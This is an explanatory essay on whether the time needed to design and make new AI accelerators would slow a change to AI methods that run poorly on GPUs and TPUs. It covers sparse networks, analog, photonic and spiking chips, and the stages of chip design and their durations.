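# Chip lead times and how fast AI could move to methods that need new hardware

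## Why might the time it takes to make chips slow a change in how AI is built?

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by gradient descent, which means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Training large networks this way is the present paradigm, or basic method of building AI. The calculations run on accelerators, chips made to do machine-learning arithmetic fast. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for computer graphics, and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres.

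If a better method ran poorly on existing chips, somebody would have to design a different chip, get a factory to make it and install it in large numbers. The lead time of a piece of hardware is the time from deciding on it to having it in use, and for a new accelerator this takes years. If nobody can shorten it much, it limits how fast the field could change methods, however quickly the idea arrived.

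The limit matters most to people who expect the research to go quickly. The online essay *Foom & Doom 1* puts the work needed to take a future paradigm from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. If so little research is needed, hardware would be one of the few things left to slow the change. Another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates when such a paradigm might come using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Language models built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, are nine years old by the essay's count, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance of an equally exciting advance within three years. It gives the same chance of a change as large as deep learning itself within five years. A rule of thumb applied to two cases is weak evidence, but it is enough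 to make the speed of a changeover a practical question.

### What accelerators do well

Most of what a neural network does is multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. This suits AI chips because large matrix multiplications get a lot of calculation out of each number fetched from memory. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about 2N³ operations on 2N² input numbers, or N operations per number. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of length N item by item and adds up the results, takes about 2N operations on 2N numbers, or one per number. AI chips can calculate much faster than their memory can supply data, so large matrix multiplications keep them busy, while dot products leave them idle while data arrives. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter in a textbook that Google DeepMind engineers wrote around the company's JAX software, gives this as a large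 part of the reason developers favour designs full of matrix multiplication. It estimates that training a Transformer takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), counting only matrix multiplications because the other steps are too small to affect a first estimate.

Chip designers have built their hardware around matrix multiplication. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory. The core contains a grid of multipliers, 128 by 128 in most versions, and matrices smaller than the grid leave part of it idle. GPUs are more flexible but also favor matrix multiplication. Hazy Research (2024), a group at Stanford, calculated that Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units and about 60 trillion in everything else. A program that doesn't use the matrix units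 therefore has access to at most 6% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. To match the speed of a matrix-based method on the same chip, a method that doesn't use matrix multiplication would have to reach the same result with roughly a sixteenth of the operations.

Later Nvidia chips offer a small example of how a mismatch between method and hardware gets repaired. With the Blackwell generation, Nvidia doubled matrix throughput, but the units that calculate exponentials, which Transformers need in every layer, improved more slowly and became a bottleneck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that programmers worked around this on chips customers already owned by replacing the hardware exponential with a polynomial approximation that ran on faster parts of the chip. Nvidia also sped up the exponential units in newer chips, which customers had to buy to benefit. According to *Fast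 Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), the Blackwell Ultra version doubled the units' speed for key instructions, and Nvidia reports gains of two to four times over Blackwell for its next generation, Rubin.

Accelerators can run programs that nobody had in mind when designing them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports on OpenAI's first accelerator, which the company's team showed running the video game Doom. But a new method of building AI has to compete with the old method at the same cost, and a chip's flexibility reduces its efficiency. According to slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a university computing course, GPUs are about ten times as efficient as an ordinary processor, while circuits made for a single task are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. Such a single-task circuit is not programmable, and it costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Engineers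 can try an unusual design at once on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, but these are slower than a chip made for one purpose and hard to program.

A hardware-dependent paradigm is a method that is competitive only on hardware that is not yet widely installed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives that name to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. The fear is that good hardware-dependent methods will lose out this way.

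### From idea to installed chip

A new accelerator begins as an architecture, a plan for which calculations the chip should do fast, how much memory it should have and how data should move between them. Designers settle this plan years before customers can use the chip. JAX's textbook *How to Scale Your Model* describes this as a bet on what algorithms will look like by then, and says TPUs would have been a costly mistake if neural networks had changed fundamentally.

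Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do but not where they go. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that follow. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates. During layout, engineers and their software place the large blocks and the gates on the chip, distribute the clock signal that keeps them in step, and route the wires. Verification, which checks the design against its specification, continues throughout the process, and a failure at any point can send the team back to an earlier stage. When the design passes its final checks, the team sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

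The factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each fab works with particular process nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology, and gives designers a kit of technical information for each process. A design is therefore tied to one node from early on. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how the fab makes a set of photomasks, stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and uses them to build up the chip layer by layer through hundreds of steps. Workers at another plant usually cut the wafer into separate chips and test them. Accelerators also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single unit. This step has its own machines and limits on output.

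The first finished chips go to the designers' laboratory for bring-up, when engineers test them and get software to run. If they find faults or weaknesses, they may order a respin, a corrected version that has to go through the factory again. Volume production follows. Technicians then mount the accelerators in servers and the servers in racks, in buildings with enough electricity, cooling and networking to run them.

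A company can be far along this chain and still have almost no chips to use. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom, had passed tape-out and that engineering samples were running AI models in the laboratory. Two months later Shan and colleagues found that the samples performed very well against Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A revised version was already in the fab, but volume production had not begun.

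A new chip can be considered ready on at least two dates, when the first one works and when chips exist in useful numbers. Researchers can show that a method works with a handful of samples, but training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The total computing power available can grow independently of both dates, because developers can buy more of the chips they already use. An Epoch AI analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite attributes about 40% of the growth in the computing power behind training runs to larger numbers of chips, about 27% to better chips and the rest to longer runs.

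### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the case for expecting a slow changeover has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the methods that might replace today's paradigm need different hardware. To test this, one has to take the candidate methods individually and ask how badly each would run on GPUs and TPUs.
2. That hardware takes years to arrive. The evidence here is the record of past projects: how long teams took to design a chip and get a first one working, how long companies take to add factories or a new manufacturing process, and how long finished chips wait before they are running in data centres.
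3. AI cannot shorten those years by much. The most contested evidence concerns Google's use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to lay out chips. Newer AI tools for design and verification bear on this premise as well.
4. Therefore a change of paradigm would be slow even if the idea came tomorrow. Two things test the conclusion: how far AI systems that do AI research could get on the chips that already exist, and whether they could quickly bring in a method that needs something else.

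Some people who build accelerators defend Premise 1. In *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog of the computer-architecture society SIGARCH, Google DeepMind engineers Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) argue that AI chips create "technological inertia". Researchers choose methods that suit the chips, and companies then build chips that suit those methods even more closely. An idea that needs a chip nobody sells may never be developed. They also present the opposing view, drawn from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power eventually win, as neural networks did. On this view, a single standard type of hardware speeds everyone up. The history so far fits both accounts, because a method that failed because it lacked a suitable chip leaves little evidence of how good it would have been.

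Even if all three premises hold, they show only that some changes of paradigm would be slow, because premise 1 covers only some successor methods. A successor might still happen to suit GPUs, or be so much more efficient that it wins even if it suits them poorly. Premise 3 is also a claim about the future, and past lead times are weak evidence for it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in different ways AI could speed up its own development. Better software takes months to have an effect because a new model must be trained. Better chip technology takes many months because factories must adopt it and produce a stock of chips, and raising chip output takes years because new fabs must be built. The paper adds that all these delays might shrink as AI speeds up technology in general. It also considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI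 improves AI software fast enough for progress to accelerate without additional hardware.

### Four cases and two kinds of shortage

How long a new method would have to wait depends on what it needs, and four cases cover most of the possibilities:

- (a) The method runs well on installed chips. Developers can start at once on fixed hardware, the stock of accelerators already in place, and the delay consists of research, programming and training.
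- (b) The method needs a new digital chip, but an existing process node can make it. The whole chain from architecture to installation applies, with factories and design kits already there. Jalapeño followed this route, on the same node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as Nvidia's Rubin, although it is a matrix-multiplying chip for the current paradigm.
- (c) The method needs more manufacturing capacity. A good chip may already exist on paper or in the laboratory, and the wait is for fabs, packaging lines or memory plants.
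- (d) The method needs a new kind of device. Analog chips, for instance, store a network's parameters as tiny electrical resistances in the memory itself, so the data does not have to travel to a separate processor. The newsletter article *We wouldn't build a GPU today* reports companies claiming energy savings of up to 1,000 times for unconventional hardware, and warns that these are the vendors' own early estimates with no independent benchmark behind them. Such a device may need new materials and manufacturing steps before the chain in case (b) can even begin.

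A method can move from one case to another. A new digital chip starts in case (b), but if it succeeds, demand may exceed what factories can make, which would put it in case (c). A new device from case (d) would probably face the same limit later.

Cases (b) and (d) begin with a shortage of the right kind of chip. The world could have tens of millions of GPUs but no chips that run the new method well, and buying more GPUs would not help. Case (c) is an overall shortage of chips, a familiar problem for the industry. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processor silicon. Memory and packaging therefore limited the supply of AI chips that year, while the fabs that make the processors had far more room.

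A new accelerator that needs the same memory and packaging as existing ones would compete with them for both. While supply stays tight, each new unit would mean roughly one fewer of the old kind, so the right kind of chip would become less scarce without much change in the total number of accelerators. A design that didn't need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would avoid part of the wait. Either way, the chips would need data centres to run in. Epoch AI's estimates leave out servers, networking, cooling and power, and Shan and colleagues point out that data-centre operators can add accelerators on a very different timescale from grid connections.

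## Which new methods would need new hardware?

Hooker bases the idea of a hardware lottery on historical examples, the oldest of which is the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. In principle its users could have programmed it to do any calculation, but Babbage never built it, partly because he couldn't make the parts precisely enough. Nobody carried the design forward after he died in 1871. Engineers rediscovered ideas such as the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, when electronic components let them show that the ideas worked.

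Neural networks are a more telling example. Hooker dates backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust each parameter, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the convolutional networks that later became standard for images. Deep networks took another two to three decades to become widely accepted, and Hooker attributes much of that delay to hardware. The ordinary processors of the time (CPUs) fetched data from memory through one narrow channel, which made them poorly suited to matrix multiplication. Several groups built special neural-network chips in the 1990s, but every revision meant paying for custom silicon, and there were too few customers to support the expense. GPUs later removed the hardware obstacle. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team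 managed the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Babbage's engine had to wait for a new kind of component. Neural networks also had to wait for suitable hardware, but the final step needed no new hardware project because companies were already selling the right chip for video games. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper critical of the field's reliance on one architecture, argues that hardware determined which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research. It does not argue that the alternatives were better.

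Hooker argues that specialised chips have made unusual ideas harder to pursue. For decades CPUs got faster at everything, so unusual ideas benefited along with popular ones, but an accelerator mainly speeds up the operations its designers chose. Hooker also says a chip is worth making only if its use will last more than three years, which gives designers a reason to favour models that already have customers.

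### What it costs to be unusual

Two older studies tried to measure this penalty. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard drew on their own work with capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. The main calculation ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Programmers make accelerators run fast by using kernels, short programs each tuned for one operation, and the existing kernels didn't suit capsule networks.

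Compilers that write kernels automatically did not help much. Barham and Isard found that an hour of automatic searching could still produce code eight times too slow, even for an ordinary convolution, a far more familiar operation. A tool called Tensor Comprehensions beat hand-tuned code after searching for about 17 minutes, but only for a single kernel, and a whole network needs many. The best workaround was to assemble capsules from operations that the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than the calculation required.

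Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, examined many functions instead of one method in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). They listed every function in three widely used machine-learning libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. From each library they took the 20 most used functions and five at random from each tenth of the popularity ranking, which left 63 to 65 per library after exclusions. They ran the libraries' own tests for those functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. A function counted as failing if any of its tests would not run.

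| Library | Functions failing on GPU | Functions failing on TPU | Change in speed from GPU to TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | All slower, 81.4% of them by more than ten times |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% slower |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 91.8% faster |

The worst slowdown was in a PyTorch sorting function, which took about 6,000 times as long on the TPU. Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

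These numbers mostly measure missing or badly fitted software, so they support Hooker less strongly than they appear to. Google developed JAX with TPUs in mind, and nearly all the JAX functions ran on the same TPU where many PyTorch functions failed. Mince and colleagues also point out that their tests were very short, so delays in moving data and compiling code may weigh more heavily than they would in a long training run. The software and chips are now several generations old. The study also compares two kinds of chip that both specialise in matrix multiplication, so it provides little evidence about methods that suit neither.

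Programmers can write a missing kernel in weeks or months, and AI systems that write low-level code may shorten that further, but adding a missing circuit requires a new chip, which takes longer.

### A test for whether a method has to wait

Whether a new method can compete on existing chips depends on how many fewer operations it needs and how fast the chips run it. Suppose the current method needs C operations to reach a certain level of ability, and a chip performs them at a rate R, so training takes C/R. A new method reaches the same level with g times fewer operations, but the chip runs it at only a fraction u of that rate, so training takes (C/g)/(uR). The new method therefore trains g × u times as fast as the current one, and is faster on existing chips when g × u is greater than 1.

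Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the incumbent's computation, so g = 10. If it runs at 5% of the incumbent's efficiency (u = 0.05), g × u is 0.5 and it takes twice as long as the incumbent. At 20% efficiency, g × u is 2 and it takes half as long. The only difference between the two cases is how well the method fits the chip. It breaks even at u = 0.1.

A low u is realistic. A method that can't use an H100's matrix units would have a u of at most about 0.06 and a break-even g of about 16, based on the figures given earlier. Irregular memory access can lower u further.

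The test also defines "hardware-dependent" more exactly. Let v be the method's efficiency on a chip made for it, relative to the incumbent's on a present chip of similar cost. The method is hardware-dependent if g × u is below 1 and g × v is above 1. If both products are below 1, the method is worse than the incumbent even on a chip made for it.

Very large savings outweigh the hardware penalty. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give the example of k-d trees, a way of organising data so that a program can find near matches without checking every item. They estimate that the speed-up from this one algorithm is about as large as the 30,000-fold gain in chips between the 1980s and 2020. An improvement close to that size would far exceed a penalty of 16. In some cases the saving also grows with the size of the problem. If the incumbent's work rises with N² and the new method's with N, then g rises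 in proportion to N and exceeds any fixed penalty once N is large enough. Hardware dependence is therefore mainly a problem for methods with a moderate advantage, which on an H100 means a factor between 1 and 16.

Developers could wait for a chip designed for a method in that range, but the incumbent would keep improving in the meantime. If the incumbent becomes m times more efficient every year and the chip takes T years, the new method must by then be m to the power T times as efficient as today's incumbent to keep up. With m = 3 and T = 3, that factor is 27. A method with g = 10 that did not improve during those three years would have only 10/27, or 37%, of the incumbent's efficiency, even on a perfectly suitable chip (v = 1). The incumbent would have caught up with it after about two years and one month.

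With these figures, a method that avoids the matrix units but keeps the rest of an H100 busy needs a new chip only if g is below about 16, and the new chip helps it only if g is above 27. No value of g meets both conditions, so waiting for a new chip would not be worthwhile for such a method.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the new method doesn't improve. If it improves r-fold each year, the required lead falls to (m/r) to the power T. With r = 2 the required lead is about 3.4, and methods with a g between 3.4 and 16 would again be worth a chip. Improvements that help both methods, such as better training data, don't raise the required lead. A special chip might also have a v well above 1 if the new method uses operations that are cheaper to build in silicon than multiplication. Continued improvement in the existing method is a real obstacle, but its size depends on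 how many people are working on the alternative, and a method without hardware tends not to attract many.

### Sparse networks, the best-measured candidate

In a sparse network, most of the numbers are zero, and a program that skips the zeros does far less computation. The zeros can be in the parameters, also called weights, or in the activations, the signals that pass between layers for a particular input. In 2020, Hooker named sparsity as a technique that the hardware of the day held back, and predicted that the next few generations of chips or kernels would correct this bias against it.

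Unstructured sparsity, where the zeros may fall anywhere, is the difficult case because matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers. Suppose 99% of the weights are zero and the rest are scattered at random. A block of 16 by 16 holds 256 weights, and the chance that all of them are zero is 0.99 to the power 256, or about 8%. A program that skips empty blocks would still have to process about 92% of all blocks. *HASTE* (2026) explains that many supposedly sparse methods therefore only simulate sparsity. They run the full calculation and use a mask to set the unwanted weights to zero, so they save hardly any time.

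Nvidia's chips have some support for sparsity. Their matrix units can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which in theory doubles their speed. The pattern is rigid, and Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) note in *Beyond Masked Sparsity* that it limits usable sparsity to 50%, while the methods that interest them reach 90% or more.

Their own answer was a new kernel, SNACK, that stores and multiplies only the non-zero weights on an ordinary GPU. They tested it on matrices with 95% zeros, which need 20 times fewer multiplications, and processed one input at a time on a consumer graphics card. Dividing their measured speed-ups by 20 gives u:

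| Matrix size | Speed compared with the full dense calculation | Implied u (g = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 × 500 | 0.9 times | 0.04 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 0.9 times | 0.04 |
| 5,000 × 5,000 | 3.5 times | 0.17 |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 6.4 times | 0.32 |

The sparse method is slower than the dense one on small matrices, even though it does a twentieth of the arithmetic, and comfortably faster on large ones. So u depends not only on the method and the chip but also on the size of the job and, even more, on the code. Nvidia's sparse library, cuSPARSE, ran the 5,000 × 5,000 case about nine times slower than the dense calculation, which makes SNACK about 31 times faster than cuSPARSE on the same card. Anyone who had tested the sparse method only with cuSPARSE would have concluded that it needed a new chip.

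The result applies only to a narrow range of cases, though. With one input at a time, a dense multiplication uses each weight once and leaves the matrix units idle while weights load from memory, so skipping weights helps a lot. With many inputs at once, the dense method reuses each weight and regains its advantage. On a data-centre GPU with only four inputs, Badour and colleagues found that another sparse library was already faster than SNACK at the larger sizes. They also compare matrices of equal size. A layer with 95% of its weights missing may be less capable than a full one, and if so, the true g is below 20.

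In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and Nvidia tested conditions closer to real training, with a million tokens in each batch. They added a small penalty for non-zero activations in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a Transformer's parameters. Over 99% of those activations went to zero with almost no loss of ability. Across seven tests, a model with two billion parameters averaged 48.8%, against 49.1% for the ordinary version. They also wrote kernels that pack the non-zero values together as the preceding multiplication finishes. With these kernels, the sparse model ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster on H100 chips.

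That speed-up is small for 99% sparsity, partly for reasons unrelated to the chip. Each feed-forward layer multiplies by three matrices of equal size, and the program must do one of the multiplications in full to find which activations are zero. Feed-forward layers take about 80% of the operations in larger models. At best, the method removes two thirds of that 80%, which leaves 47% of the work and gives a speed-up of about 2.1. The measured speed-up of 1.2 corresponds to a u of a little over a half. The benefit grew with model size, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, trained 1.5% slower with the new kernels. Cetin and colleagues tested no model above two billion parameters, so whether the trend continues to the largest models is unknown.

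CPUs handle irregular work better. *Spark Transformer* (2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemma-2 with sparse activations generated text 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core CPU. The gain may shrink when the program processes several tokens at once, because different tokens use different parts of the network.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with as few as one in a thousand weights non-zero, because such networks are easier for people to understand. The models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. The team was not trying to make them fast, and attributes part of the extra computation to its training procedure, which leaves many neurons unused, and to the lack of sparse kernels in training.

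More importantly, Gao and colleagues conclude that even a purpose-built sparse chip could never do as much arithmetic per unit of area as a dense one. A chip for scattered weights has to carry each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip fills with multipliers. In the test, v would therefore stay below 1. A sparse chip could still be worth building if g were large enough to compensate, but the likely gain is smaller than the count of skipped zeros suggests.

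*Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) reviews several partial solutions that designers have proposed for GPU matrix units, including one that multiplies two sparse matrices directly. That design is efficient only at low sparsity because of how it records the positions of the zeros. Changes like these would require new digital chips made with existing manufacturing processes, which is case (b). Hooker's prediction has come partly true. New kernels have moved some sparse methods into case (a) by making them run well on installed chips, and they have helped more at high sparsity than the new circuits have.

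### Spiking, analog, photonic and thermodynamic chips

Other candidate methods start from the hardware. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) asks whether it is a coincidence that the most popular algorithms consist mainly of the operation GPUs do best. It proposes designing algorithms and ASICs (chips made for a particular application) together around the physics of silicon circuits. The published demonstrations below date from 2023 to 2025, and all are far smaller than the systems they would have to replace.

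**Spiking or neuromorphic chips** imitate nerve cells. Their artificial neurons send a signal only when something changes, and each one keeps its memory close by. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, after replacing its matrix multiplications with simpler operations. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as Transformer models on a small GPU of the kind used in portable devices, and used half the energy. The test covered only running the model, and it provides little evidence about training or about how Loihi 2 compares with data-centre GPUs. Loihi 2 is a digital chip that Intel makes in an ordinary fab, so spiking methods of this type belong in case (b).

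**Analog in-memory chips** multiply by passing current through the resistances that hold the weights. In *Nature* in 2023, IBM researchers described a chip with 35 million phase-change memory devices, each of which stores a value in the structure of a tiny piece of glass-like material. The chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt. Five of these chips ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, trained beforehand in software, at close to its normal accuracy. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times as many, and errors in analog values accumulate from layer to layer. This is case (d), a new kind of device.

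**Photonic chips** calculate with light. In 2025 Lightmatter reported, also in *Nature*, a photonic processor that ran an image classifier, the 2018 language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second using about 80 watts, roughly a fifteenth of the matrix throughput of one H100. Converting signals between light and electronics uses energy, and the processor still relied on electronic circuits for memory and control. The processor also belongs in case (d).

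**Thermodynamic chips** use the random noise in electrical circuits to draw samples from probability distributions, whereas conventional chips have to simulate that randomness with arithmetic. In 2025, Normal Computing published results from an eight-cell prototype on a circuit board that drew random samples and inverted 8×8 matrices. The same year, Extropic projected from simulation and analysis that its design could match GPUs on a simple image-generation task with about 10,000 times less energy, but that task is much simpler than running a language model. Extropic's design uses ordinary transistors, so it might be closer to case (b) than to case (d), but nobody knows how well it would scale.

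Analog and photonic chips mostly multiply matrices, so if they succeed, they will make the present paradigm cheaper. A developer could move existing networks onto them without any new theory of how to build AI. They are therefore a weak example of a new method held back by old chips, even though they are the most exotic hardware on the list. Spiking and thermodynamic designs are better examples because they suit algorithms that GPUs run awkwardly. But nobody has yet shown that those algorithms match large Transformers at equal computation, a problem that new chips can't solve, so their g is unknown.

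### How general the existing chips are

The opposing view is that accelerators are more general than they look and that developers can rewrite most successor methods to suit them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call this practice "MatMul-reduction". Researchers express a problem that isn't about matrices as a chain of matrix multiplications and immediately benefit from decades of work on compilers and chips.

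Some forms of sparsity suit existing GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models, which are common among today's leading systems, send each token through only a small part of the network. This resembles unstructured sparsity, but each "expert" is a solid block of weights, so the matrix units stay busy. *EcoSpa* (2025) removes entire rows and columns from pairs of matrices that work together, leaving smaller matrices with no gaps. It trained a one-billion-parameter model 21% faster with half the memory, using standard PyTorch operations and no special kernels. Cetin and colleagues needed elaborate new code to get about the same gain in training speed. HASTE imposes partial structure by making groups of related outputs share the same pattern of inputs, so that the GPU can fetch the data in an orderly way.

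Work outside machine learning suggests the same thing. *Hierarchical Recursive Precision for Accelerating Symmetric Linear Solves on MXUs* (2026) solves large systems of linear equations, a standard problem in scientific computing, by breaking them into ever smaller pieces so that matrix units do most of the computation. One high-level program ran on both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X. It was slower on the AMD chip, partly because the programming language did not yet support a mixed-precision multiplication there. Linear equations are an easy case for matrix units, since they are already expressed as matrices.

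Rewriting a method has drawbacks too. The capsule-network workaround also used standard operations, but it moved 100 times more data than necessary. Forcing a method into blocks may also remove what made it attractive. A mixture of experts can't connect arbitrary pairs of neurons, and the networks of Gao and colleagues are easy to interpret because their few connections can go anywhere. In the test, rewriting raises u and often lowers g. Experiments have to determine whether the product rises, and for sparse networks it usually has.

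Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are not convinced that everything can take this form, and note that nobody has shown that all aspects of intelligence reduce to matrix multiplication. They mention alternatives such as Fast Feedforward Networks, which follow a branching path through a tree instead of doing one large multiplication, and Stella Nera, an accelerator design that replaces multiplication with table look-ups and additions. They would prefer to make the dominant chips more general, as Nvidia did when it made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientists. If chip companies do this, u will rise for many methods at once, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

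The examples of successful rewriting also come from a biased sample. Researchers publish the versions that run well on GPUs and drop many of the others before anyone measures them, so the published record somewhat overstates how well accelerators can handle new methods. Even so, the sparse-network results show that it is risky to call a method hardware-dependent just because its first implementation is slow. In Badour and colleagues' tests, better code alone made a 31-fold difference on the same chip, which is more than the gap between an H100's matrix units and the rest of its arithmetic.

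## How long does it take to design an AI chip and get the first one working?

If nobody can adapt a new method to GPUs, but it would beat existing methods on hardware made for it, someone has to design that hardware. Published figures for how long this takes range from 15 months to more than four years. Most of the spread comes from people measuring between different start and end points, though some reflects real differences between chips. For a large accelerator on an existing manufacturing process, two to three years from concept to first working chip is a fair estimate. Each pass through the factory accounts for only two to four months of that.

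### The stages in order

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the work into thirteen stages, many of which overlap. Few companies publish how long each stage takes. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, architecture, RTL, verification and physical design are each measured in quarters of a year on an ordinary project. The table combines these two sources with the totals discussed below. Its entries for architecture, packaging, bring-up and respins are rough estimates.

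| Stage | Typical duration | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | 6 to 18 months | Engineers' and managers' decisions |
| RTL | Six months or more, overlapping with verification | Engineers' work |
| Verification | About half of the project's time | Engineers' work, and computer time for tests |
| Physical design | Six months or more, partly overlapping | Engineers' work, and running time of layout software |
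| Masks and wafer processing, after tape-out | 2 to 4 months | Physical processing |
| Packaging the first samples | Weeks | Physical processing |
| Bring-up | Three weeks to several months | Engineers' work, and reliability tests of fixed length |
| Each respin | Three months or more | Redesign, then another pass through the factory |

During planning and architecture, engineers simulate designs with different sizes of memories, arithmetic units and internal links. Managers schedule the project around others that need the same people, and they tell suppliers early how many wafers, memory stacks and packages they expect to need. A mistake at this stage can stay hidden for years, because a chip can work exactly as planned and still not be what its users need. A method that needs new hardware adds further delay, because designers can't settle the circuits until researchers know which operations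 the method uses.

Engineers then write the RTL. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of it is new in most large chips. The rest consists of blocks, including memory controllers and links to other chips, that the company has used before or licensed from firms such as Arm and Synopsys. A chip for an unusual method could reuse many of these blocks, so its designers could concentrate on a new computing core, although fitting the blocks together is also difficult.

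Verification takes the most effort. Engineers build a test program that generates millions of random but legal inputs, runs the design in simulation and compares the results with a reference model. On some blocks they also use formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input. However, the formal tools run out of capacity on wide arithmetic circuits. Teams measure how much of the design their tests have exercised. The first 90% of test cases go quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks of writing special tests.

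Some of the wait is computer time. Simulating RTL on ordinary processors is so slow that companies load the design onto large arrays of FPGAs, called emulators, which run it about 1,000 times faster, at around 50 MHz. One second of operation on a 2 GHz chip is two billion clock cycles, which take an emulator 40 seconds and a simulator about 11 hours. Emulators also let programmers start on drivers and firmware months before the first chip exists. Buying more machines lets a team run more tests at once, but somebody still has to find the cause of each failure. Siemens' *Part 8*, which covers staffing in the company's 2022 survey of chip projects, reports that verification engineers spend more time debugging than on anything else, and that debugging time is hard to predict.

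When the tests pass and cover enough of the design, managers freeze the RTL, and any later change needs a formal order and fresh checks. In physical design, the layout stage, engineers rerun their software until every signal arrives on time and the chip stays within its power limit. If a path is too slow, they may have to change the RTL. The last checks compare the layout with thousands of geometric rules from the factory. Designers scatter spare gates around the chip in advance so they can fix some late bugs by connecting a few of them.

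After tape-out, engineers can do little to get the chip sooner. Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks, and wafer manufacture generally at three to four months. Customers can save several weeks by paying for "hot lots", wafers that move ahead of others in the queue. If the circuit is wrong, a new set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and manufacturing has to start again. The chips also need packaging before engineers can debug them. Packaging probably takes weeks for a small batch of samples, and qualifying a package for production takes longer.

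The first version of a chip, which engineers call A0, sometimes does not start. If it runs but has faults, they work around as many as they can in firmware. They also age chips at high temperature to find the ones that would fail early. These tests usually last 72 to 168 hours, or up to 1,000 hours for chips used in cars and aircraft, and faster engineers would not shorten them.

Faults that firmware can't work around lead to a respin. For a minor respin, engineers change a few of the masks for the wiring layers. They may first test the fix on an existing sample by cutting and adding wires with an ion beam. A major respin repeats the design, verification and layout work and usually needs a full set of new masks. The first version of a chip, A0, rarely goes into production, according to Wong and colleagues. Intel's long-delayed Sapphire Rapids server processor reached version E5.

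Even if a team could design a chip in a day, it would still wait two to four months for the factory to make the first silicon, or four to eight months if it needed one full respin, plus packaging time. Hot lots would shorten this somewhat. But if a project takes 18 months from RTL to bring-up, two to four months is only 11–22% of the total, and nearly all the rest is engineers' work and computer time. The premise that AI cannot shorten lead times by much is therefore weaker for design than for manufacturing.

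### Google's first TPU

The best-documented fast project dates from before AI-assisted design. In 2013 Google projected that it would need to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It started an urgent chip project late that year, according to The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*. The chip's designers, Jouppi, Young and colleagues, report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that they designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months.

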